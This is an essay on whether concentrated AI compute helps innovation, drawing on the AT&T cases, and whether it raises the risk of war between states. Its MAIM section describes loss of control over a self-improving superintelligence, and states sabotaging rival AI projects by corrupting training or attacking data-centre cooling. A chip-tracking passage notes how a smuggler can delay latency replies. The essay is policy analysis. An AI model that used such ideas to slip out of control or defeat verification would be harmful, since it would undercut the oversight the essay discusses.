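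Some evidence suggests that firms invest more when they keep more of the gains. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined 800,000 scientific publications by American public companies between 1980 and 2015. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when rivals' inventions did.

ITIF's *Mega Firms Are More Crucial Than Ever for Innovation* (2023) summarises a study which found that the 50 public companies with the largest sales produced a large and growing share of patents that combine technologies in new ways. The study compared these companies only with other public companies, which leaves out most start-ups. A very large company can also face strong competitors, so the result is stronger evidence about size than about market power.

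### The inverted U

In 2005 Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues combined the arguments for and against competition in one theory. As an illustration, suppose two firms with equally good products each earn 40 a year. A firm that pulled ahead would earn 70, and one that fell behind would earn 10. If customers found it easier to switch, two equal firms might earn only 15 each. Pulling ahead would then be worth 55 instead of 30, which would give equal rivals more reason to innovate. But a firm that had fallen behind would gain only 5 by catching up, instead of 30, so it may give up.

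In theory, innovation rises with competition at first and then falls. Rivals facing weak competition have little reason to pull ahead and tend to stay level, so more competition mostly encourages them to innovate. Once competition is fierce, one firm has usually pulled ahead already, and more competition mostly discourages the others. Aghion and colleagues found this rise and fall among British listed firms between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

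Later tests had mixed results. Juan Correa (2012) reanalysed the same data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, with no clear relationship afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. A laboratory experiment that Aghion and others published in 2018 supports the reasoning behind the curve. When competition increased, participants who were level with their rivals invested more in research, and those who were behind invested less.

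This suggests that the technological gap between rivals matters more than their number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of one another, so competition should push all three to innovate. A chip start-up that is years behind Nvidia has less to gain from trying to catch up. But the theory only applies if a firm with a better product can sell it, and a rival that controls access to customers may prevent that.

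### What happened when AT&T had to share its patents

The best evidence on how control of infrastructure affects innovation comes from the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. In the 1950s it controlled 85% of local telephone facilities in the United States and 98% of long-distance facilities. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the solar cell.

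The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs and lobbied against a break-up. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. About 58% of these patents were mainly useful in other industries, where Bell could not exclude competitors. Economists can therefore compare the effect of free licensing in markets that Bell controlled with its effect in markets that Bell did not.

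Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, because inventors have to cite the patents they build on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies that came from the same year and technical field and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

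Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954, the year Bell offered to license its patents. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. The increase was 32% among individual inventors and young, small companies, but only about 6% among everyone else. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent agreements with Bell, and they did not cite its patents any more than before. This makes it unlikely that Bell's inventions had just become more useful to everyone in 1955.

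Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications. A newcomer could now copy Bell's telephones but had hardly anyone to sell them to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones to the network.

Watzinger and colleagues also counted all new patents, whether or not they cited Bell's. In the five years after the decree, patenting by other companies rose about 25% in the narrow fields that contained a free Bell patent, compared with similar fields that did not. This comparison is weaker, because inventors were much more active in Bell's fields before the decree. The estimates also depend on the method. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft, put the rise at 7% for citations and 17% for patenting. The version published in 2020 still found a lasting increase in innovation only outside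 telecommunications.

Bell did not cut its research after losing the patents. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, though it concentrated more on telecommunications. But regulators set Bell's prices to give it a steady return on its investments, so it had little reason to save money on research. An AI developer without regulated returns might well spend less on research if it had to give away its technology.

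### What happened when the government broke up Bell

Rivals kept complaining that Bell shut them out, and the government sued again in 1974. This time Bell had to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent at the start of 1984. The local companies could now buy equipment from anyone and had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

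Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies where it was not active. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31%. These inventors also explored a wider range of technical approaches. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the company produced as many top inventions as before. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found a 15% rise in oil patents after the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

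Free access to patents had done little for innovation in telecommunications, but innovation increased substantially after the break-up gave competitors a route to customers. The companies were separated at the same time as the equal-access rule began, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, because they include inventions that never become products and miss those that companies keep secret, as AI developers often do.

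### What the evidence from AI shows

Exclusive data could hold back AI researchers much as Bell's patents held back small inventors. Kwon and Porter (2025) consider what companies' use of such data means for innovation and competition policy in *Use of exclusive data for corporate research on machine learning and artificial intelligence*. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) found that only 21.7% of machine-learning papers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft used internal data, and that the use of open data was increasing. But published papers probably understate how much exclusive data matters, because companies have good reason not to publish work based on their most valuable data.

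Universities also have trouble getting such data on terms they can accept. A model trained on a company's records retains patterns from them, so the company wants sole control of the model, but academics need to publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. *Position* (2026) attributes the failure of many joint projects to this conflict.

The other obstacle is compute. A university with 100 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 80 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order on AI. The same chips could train a model with a billion parameters on more than a trillion words or parts of words in three days. Universities can therefore test new methods on small models, but they need companies to show whether the methods work at the largest scale.

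Much useful research does not need that scale. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 13,921 papers presented at leading conferences on language technology between 2020 and 2025. But the study covers only accepted papers, so it misses projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips.

Company money may also influence which questions researchers study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations, but are more insular and draw more on recent work. They may be cited more partly because the companies chose to fund researchers who were already successful.

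How start-ups have fared has depended heavily on money. xAI and Moonshot AI, both well funded, built models close to the best within a few years of their founding. But other start-ups could not get short bursts of compute in 2023, and nobody knows what they would have built with it.

AI has improved very quickly while the five largest owners' share of compute has grown, which is good evidence that concentrated compute has not stopped innovation. It does not show that concentration helped, because hard competition among model developers in the same years could also explain the progress. Hamdan-Livramento, Daly and colleagues suggest in *Engines that learn* that rapid improvement and concentration can occur together because the large datasets that help digital technologies improve can also concentrate markets.

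### Remedies and their cost to investment

Some economists would rather authorities waited for clear harm before intervening. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that fears of monopoly in generative AI are overstated and that early antitrust action could itself reduce innovation. The size of that risk depends on the remedy. Competition authorities also have limited reach because, as Akimitsu points out, the most concentrated layers, such as chip packaging and gallium refining, are under foreign or state control.

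**Access on equal terms** would stop a cloud company from putting a rival developer's orders last. Whether it also discourages investment depends on the price that regulators allow. Suppose a company will build a data centre only if it expects to earn at least $1 billion a year from it. It would earn $650 million by using half of the centre for its own AI, and must rent the other half to rivals. It will build if the regulated rent brings in $400 million, but not if the rent brings in only $250 million, and then rivals get no computing power from the centre either.

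Voluntary sharing is not always a good substitute for such a rule. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* describes a model in which a specialist firm shares data with a larger rival so that the rival benefits from the specialist's success. The firms then compete less on price and may invest less in innovation.

**Interoperability** means that products from different companies work together, for example because cloud services use the same commands. It makes switching easier, so a newcomer with a better product can win customers sooner. But it also discourages investment, because a provider that cannot count on keeping its customers has less reason to offer start-ups large discounts, and because a common standard can make it harder to introduce features that the standard does not cover. Regulators can limit the second problem by standardising settled functions, such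 as data storage, and leaving newer ones alone.

**Separating cloud companies from model developers** would remove the cloud companies' reason to favour their own models. This remedy is closest to the Bell break-up, but the gains might be smaller, because a developer can choose among several clouds while a telephone maker had only Bell. It would also reduce investment more, because cloud companies would no longer finance young developers as they did OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could now manage without such a backer, but the next start-up might not find other funding. Google would also lose some of the benefit of designing its chips and models together.

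**Public compute** helps researchers whom no company would fund. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) suggests that taxes on industry could pay for it. Buying 10,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million before buildings and power, about 3% of the roughly $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised Amazon. The tax would therefore hardly affect the largest companies' investment. The more serious drawback is that, while memory is scarce, chips for a public cluster would leave fewer for everyone else.

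Such a cluster could give 100 university groups 100 chips each, or complete a single run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Dividing the chips among the groups would probably produce more new ideas, since a single model of that size would soon be out of date. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, warns that infrastructure makes useful results possible but does not guarantee them, so the groups would also need skilled staff and good data. Public compute would not help a start-up that has a good model but cannot reach customers, the problem telephone makers faced after 1956.

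### When concentration should help, and how to find out

Concentration should help innovation when a project is too expensive or risky for smaller firms, the leader expects to be overtaken if it stops improving, and newcomers can still get compute and reach customers. Researchers could test each condition with data that companies and governments already have or could collect.

| Condition | Data that would test it |
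|---|---|
| Smaller firms could not do the work | The costs and results of similar projects at large and small firms, including failed projects |
| The leader fears being overtaken | The dates when developers finish and release models, compared with their lead over the next-best rival |
| Newcomers can get compute | Cloud companies' records of refused and delayed orders, and what became of those customers |
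| Newcomers can reach customers | New products from small developers before and after a large company closes or reopens a route to users |

Governments could test whether a lack of compute holds applicants back by awarding some public compute by lottery among equally good applications. If the winners produced much better work than the losers over the next few years, lack of compute was holding the losers back. Otherwise, the money might do more good elsewhere.

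Researchers could repeat the AT&T study using Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp, which regulators later ordered Meta to reverse. They could match the affected developers with similar ones that never used WhatsApp, and compare how often each group released new features before, during and after the exclusion. If the small developers that were excluded slowed down during the ban and sped up after it ended, the ban probably deprived users of new products as well as a choice of existing ones.

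## Whether concentration makes conflict between states more likely

Control of computing power may affect the balance of power between states as well as between companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between states as a cause of war. They worry that advanced AI could shift power between the United States and China very quickly, and that fear of such a shift could be dangerous even if the shift never happened.

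### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

War is destructive, so two states should both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome a war would produce instead of fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One answer is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later.

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. A would win a war today with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. But B is building better AI, and A expects its own chance of winning to fall to 0.2. B could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would leave A at most 0.3. B can promise today that A will always get 0.45, which both would prefer to fighting. But A knows that B will gain by breaking the promise once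 it is stronger, so A attacks now to get 0.4 rather than accept 0.3 or less later.

If B shared access to its AI, A's later chance might fall only to 0.35. B could then expect 0.55 from a war and might leave A as much as 0.45, which is more than A would get by fighting today. Peace becomes possible, though not certain, because B might offer only 0.25, the least that A would then accept. If p is A's chance of winning now, p′ its chance later and c the cost of war to each side, peace is possible when

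p − p′ ≤ 2c

In other words, the expected fall in A's chances must be no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Doubt about the future can also keep the peace. Suppose A sees only an even chance that B's AI will change the military balance. If the balance stays the same, A can get up to 0.6, so its best average result from waiting is 0.45. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, conclude that the United States may need to reassure its rivals only enough to keep them from attacking. It could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, or write that commitment into the rules its AI models follow.

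Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in such promises. The penalty for breaking them might look heavy today but trivial once AI has made a country much richer and stronger. New leaders may also take over, or the current ones may become more aggressive once they could dominate everyone else.

States may also go to war because they disagree about who would win. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may overrate its own strength. If A and B both think they have a 0.7 chance of winning, each expects a war to be worth 0.6 of the prize after losses from the fighting, and no division of the prize can give both of them that much.

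Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power so far between states with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state without the best AI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities, if necessary with bombs smuggled in beforehand. In the example, if nuclear retaliation raised each side's loss from war to 0.3, A would get 0.2 by fighting now and up to 0.5 by waiting. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even without good reason, could be quick to fire in a crisis.

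### A proposal to deter AI dominance through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, think that states will not wait passively for a rival to pull ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

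In their argument, a state lets AI take over all research on the next generation of AI, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The state might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the resulting superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

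Rival states could begin by spying on the developers. They could then secretly corrupt the training of a model, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb the data centre. They could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state expecting this response would not make an open bid for dominance.

The concentration of compute is central to Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, because frontier training needs a few enormous sites that states can spot by satellite and hit with missiles. Burying such a site would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Under the scheme, states would keep these sites vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that neither could feel safe in striking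 first. States would also build data centres far from cities, tell one another what would provoke an attack, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

#### Can rivals see the danger in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme assumes rivals can monitor progress and interrupt it in time. Other critics argue that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits if it proved faster.

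Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders might therefore not think an American project worth attacking, even if their spies reported on it accurately.

#### What exactly would provoke an attack?

A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford thinks nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear limit. Delaney adds that a state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

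Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable limit and that vague limits can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has tested them by shutting down the power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas developers already use AI for a growing share of their research and nothing obvious will mark the day when people stop contributing.

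#### Would threats prevent a war or start one?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat of attack gives a developer much reason to stop. If the worst that can happen is losing the project, a developer that gives it up voluntarily loses about as much, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes.

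Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the risk of escalation, and that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act. They add that a state that ignored the threat would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Their response is a fair answer to the point about costs but is less convincing on escalation, because a government that has announced it will attack under certain conditions may feel obliged to attack if its spies wrongly report that those conditions have been met.

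#### What if the compute is spread out?

A state could also train its models at many smaller sites or in hardened bunkers. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. That is an obstacle only while the state is in a close race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to hacking, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

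Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will substantially slow AI. This figure is the product of a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These are personal guesses, but they illustrate how someone can think each step is likely and still think the overall outcome is unlikely.

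Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, propose nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Protecting data centres makes an enemy less tempted to strike them in a crisis, but it also gives anyone determined to race for dominance less to fear. The disagreement is over which of these risks is worse.

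### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

States have now attacked one another's data centres. The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

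More strikes followed on both sides. One reportedly hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, which pays Iran's armed forces, according to The Yeshiva World's *Airstrike Hits Iranian Military Bank Data Center*. On 5 April an American-Israeli strike hit the data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's AI platform, according to Iranian media cited in News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July. By August, Iran and the United States had struck at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026).

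Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months after the first strikes, over 130 of Amazon's services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. The company had restored five in each place. In September, Amazon said it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

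AI data centres would be even easier to hit because they are usually much larger than the sites Iran struck. An attacker would not need to reach the chips, because disabling some of the cooling units can shut down a whole site, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, so the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would put about $250 billion of infrastructure within 200 miles of Iran.

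These attacks support the claim that large data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that fear of future AI causes wars. Iran was already at war, and it said it struck Amazon because the company served American military intelligence. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, but nobody has shown that the strikes affected the military's work. The buildings also served banks and delivery companies, which illustrates how hard it would be to confine an attack to a dangerous AI project.

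The war has not driven investors out of the Gulf. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued, despite higher insurance costs. But OpenAI had not signed its lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament renewed his threats against companies and governments that help American AI firms.

The Emirates are considering spreading the campus across the country, and officials have suggested building underground. Both are sensible precautions against drones. But if a great power did the same with its frontier data centres, it would remove the vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues' argument relies on. Its rivals could not easily tell whether it feared an attack or was preparing a bid for dominance.

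### Dependence on Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would threaten the AI industry more than the loss of any single data centre, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and most of its advanced factories are on the island. Existing chips would keep working, but the supply of new ones would collapse. If chip production stopped completely, the world would have about 15% of the computing capacity expected after two years at recent rates of growth. The actual loss would be smaller, since factories elsewhere would still make some chips.

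American developers would probably lose more than Chinese ones if a war destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain, and American export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips made in Taiwan. The controls have therefore given China less reason to want the factories to survive. This alone would be a poor reason to invade, because a war would also wreck much of the trade China depends on. China's claim to the island is also decades older than the AI industry.

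In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) describe an earlier chokepoint of this kind. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War and imported them from Chile until the British navy stopped the ships.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home, so that American AI would be less vulnerable to a crisis in Taiwan. But this could also weaken America's interest in defending the island. If leaders in Beijing expected that, they might see more reason to wait. If they valued their ability to threaten the American chip supply, they might instead see a reason to act before they lost it.

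A war that began for other reasons could also spread to AI infrastructure. Delaney observes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on data centres in America would seem much less far-fetched.

### Controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it added sweeping restrictions on China's access to data centres abroad, according to Chris Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*. Friendly countries get better terms, and the Trump administration gave the Emirates the same access to top AI chips as European countries, according to Hindustan Times. WTOP News reports that the Gulf states' AI investment deals with the United States required them to give up equivalent Chinese technology. The analyst Helima Croft said this alignment with the United States had exposed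 their AI sites to Iranian attack.

Chip controls reduce the risk of war by slowing China's progress, which makes it less able to challenge the United States. But they may also increase the risk by leading China to expect a larger fall in its future power, which would make fighting now more attractive. So far the fall looks modest, because the best Chinese models are still only about half a year behind the best American ones.

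Governments cannot enforce such controls if they do not know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each chip's owner and location, inspections, and cameras that reveal tampering. They also suggest software for checking roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. By combining several such measurements, an inspector could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to confirm that it was still in Singapore and not in China.

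Location checks do not show who is using a chip over the internet, or for what. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in the Perry World House volume that states could account for how they used all but a small amount of their compute. This is possible in principle because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, but it would require inspectors whom both sides trusted.

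Besides checking locations, some versions of the proposal might require chips to get regular permission to keep working, which would allow them to be disabled remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this mainly to stop smugglers and terrorists. But if only the US government could grant permission, every foreign buyer would have to trust it not to withhold permission in a dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that states would control jointly, which would be more reassuring but harder to agree on.

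China is now preparing its own controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website, app or programming interface. Anything already published is exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

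As drafted, the rules would give Beijing little power over people who already use Chinese models, since it cannot recall an open-weight model. The rules could matter more for the next generation of models if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work. For now, rare earths are a much stronger source of Chinese leverage.

### Does mutual dependence restrain states?

Trade can discourage war because fighting would interrupt it. In the example of A and B, A gets 0.4 by fighting now and at most 0.3 by waiting. If peace also let A keep buying chips worth 0.15 to it, waiting could be worth up to 0.45, more than it gets by fighting. But the trade gives A a reason to wait only if A expects B to keep selling.

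The First World War shows that dependence on vulnerable imports is not always enough to prevent war. Germany went to war even though it imported nitrates, a vital ingredient of its explosives, across seas that the British navy could close. Losing those imports hastened the search for a substitute, and Germany survived the blockade partly by making nitrates from air.

The United States and China are each reducing their dependence on the other. American export controls encourage Chinese chip production, and Chinese controls on minerals encourage new mines and refineries elsewhere. Neither country can end its dependence soon, because Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia and American industry still needs Chinese rare earths. Each can therefore still hurt the other, which is a reason for caution, but neither can assume that today's trade will last.

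Brundage sees a danger in complete separation. If China made its chips with different technology, methods of tracking American chips might not work on Chinese ones. With less trade to lose, both governments might also have less reason to negotiate. One advantage of separation is that neither state could force concessions by threatening to cut off the other's chip supply.

### Would a clear lead be safer?

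Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to keep their lead in compute, argue that an authoritarian lead would be more dangerous. A clear lead might also discourage war. If A's chance of winning were already 0.2 and would stay there, it would get only 0.1 by fighting and up to 0.3 by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack, even if it resented its position. A leader far ahead could also test its models more carefully without losing its lead.

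Gaining a lead is much more dangerous than already having one, because a rival can see it coming and still has time to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating for this reason. A state has reason to race only if it expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and that is also when its rivals have most reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race, so an American push for dominance could provoke it to do so.

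Supporters of a lead can reply that the United States has had far more AI compute than China for years without provoking a war. This is reasonable evidence that a lead in compute is tolerable while it brings a lead of only a few months in capability. It is weak evidence about a period when AI does most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then matter much more.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is therefore worth watching as AI takes over more of the research. If the gap stays near six months while America's advantage in compute grows, China will have little reason to expect a sudden loss of power, and the case for a coalition lead will be stronger. If it widens quickly, the danger will depend on whether AI can do what Fearon doubts, such as finding submarines or stopping nearly every incoming missile, because progress on either would frighten a nuclear-armed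 rival far more than higher test scores would.

A leading state's promise to share AI later is hard to trust because, like any rising state, it could break the promise once it is stronger. Giving a rival its own chips or a copy of a model is more credible, because the leader cannot easily take them back, but it also gives up part of the lead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework for judging how such factors affect the risk of war. Before deciding what to share, a government could use such a framework to compare how much a rival's fear would fall with how much of its own advantage it would lose.
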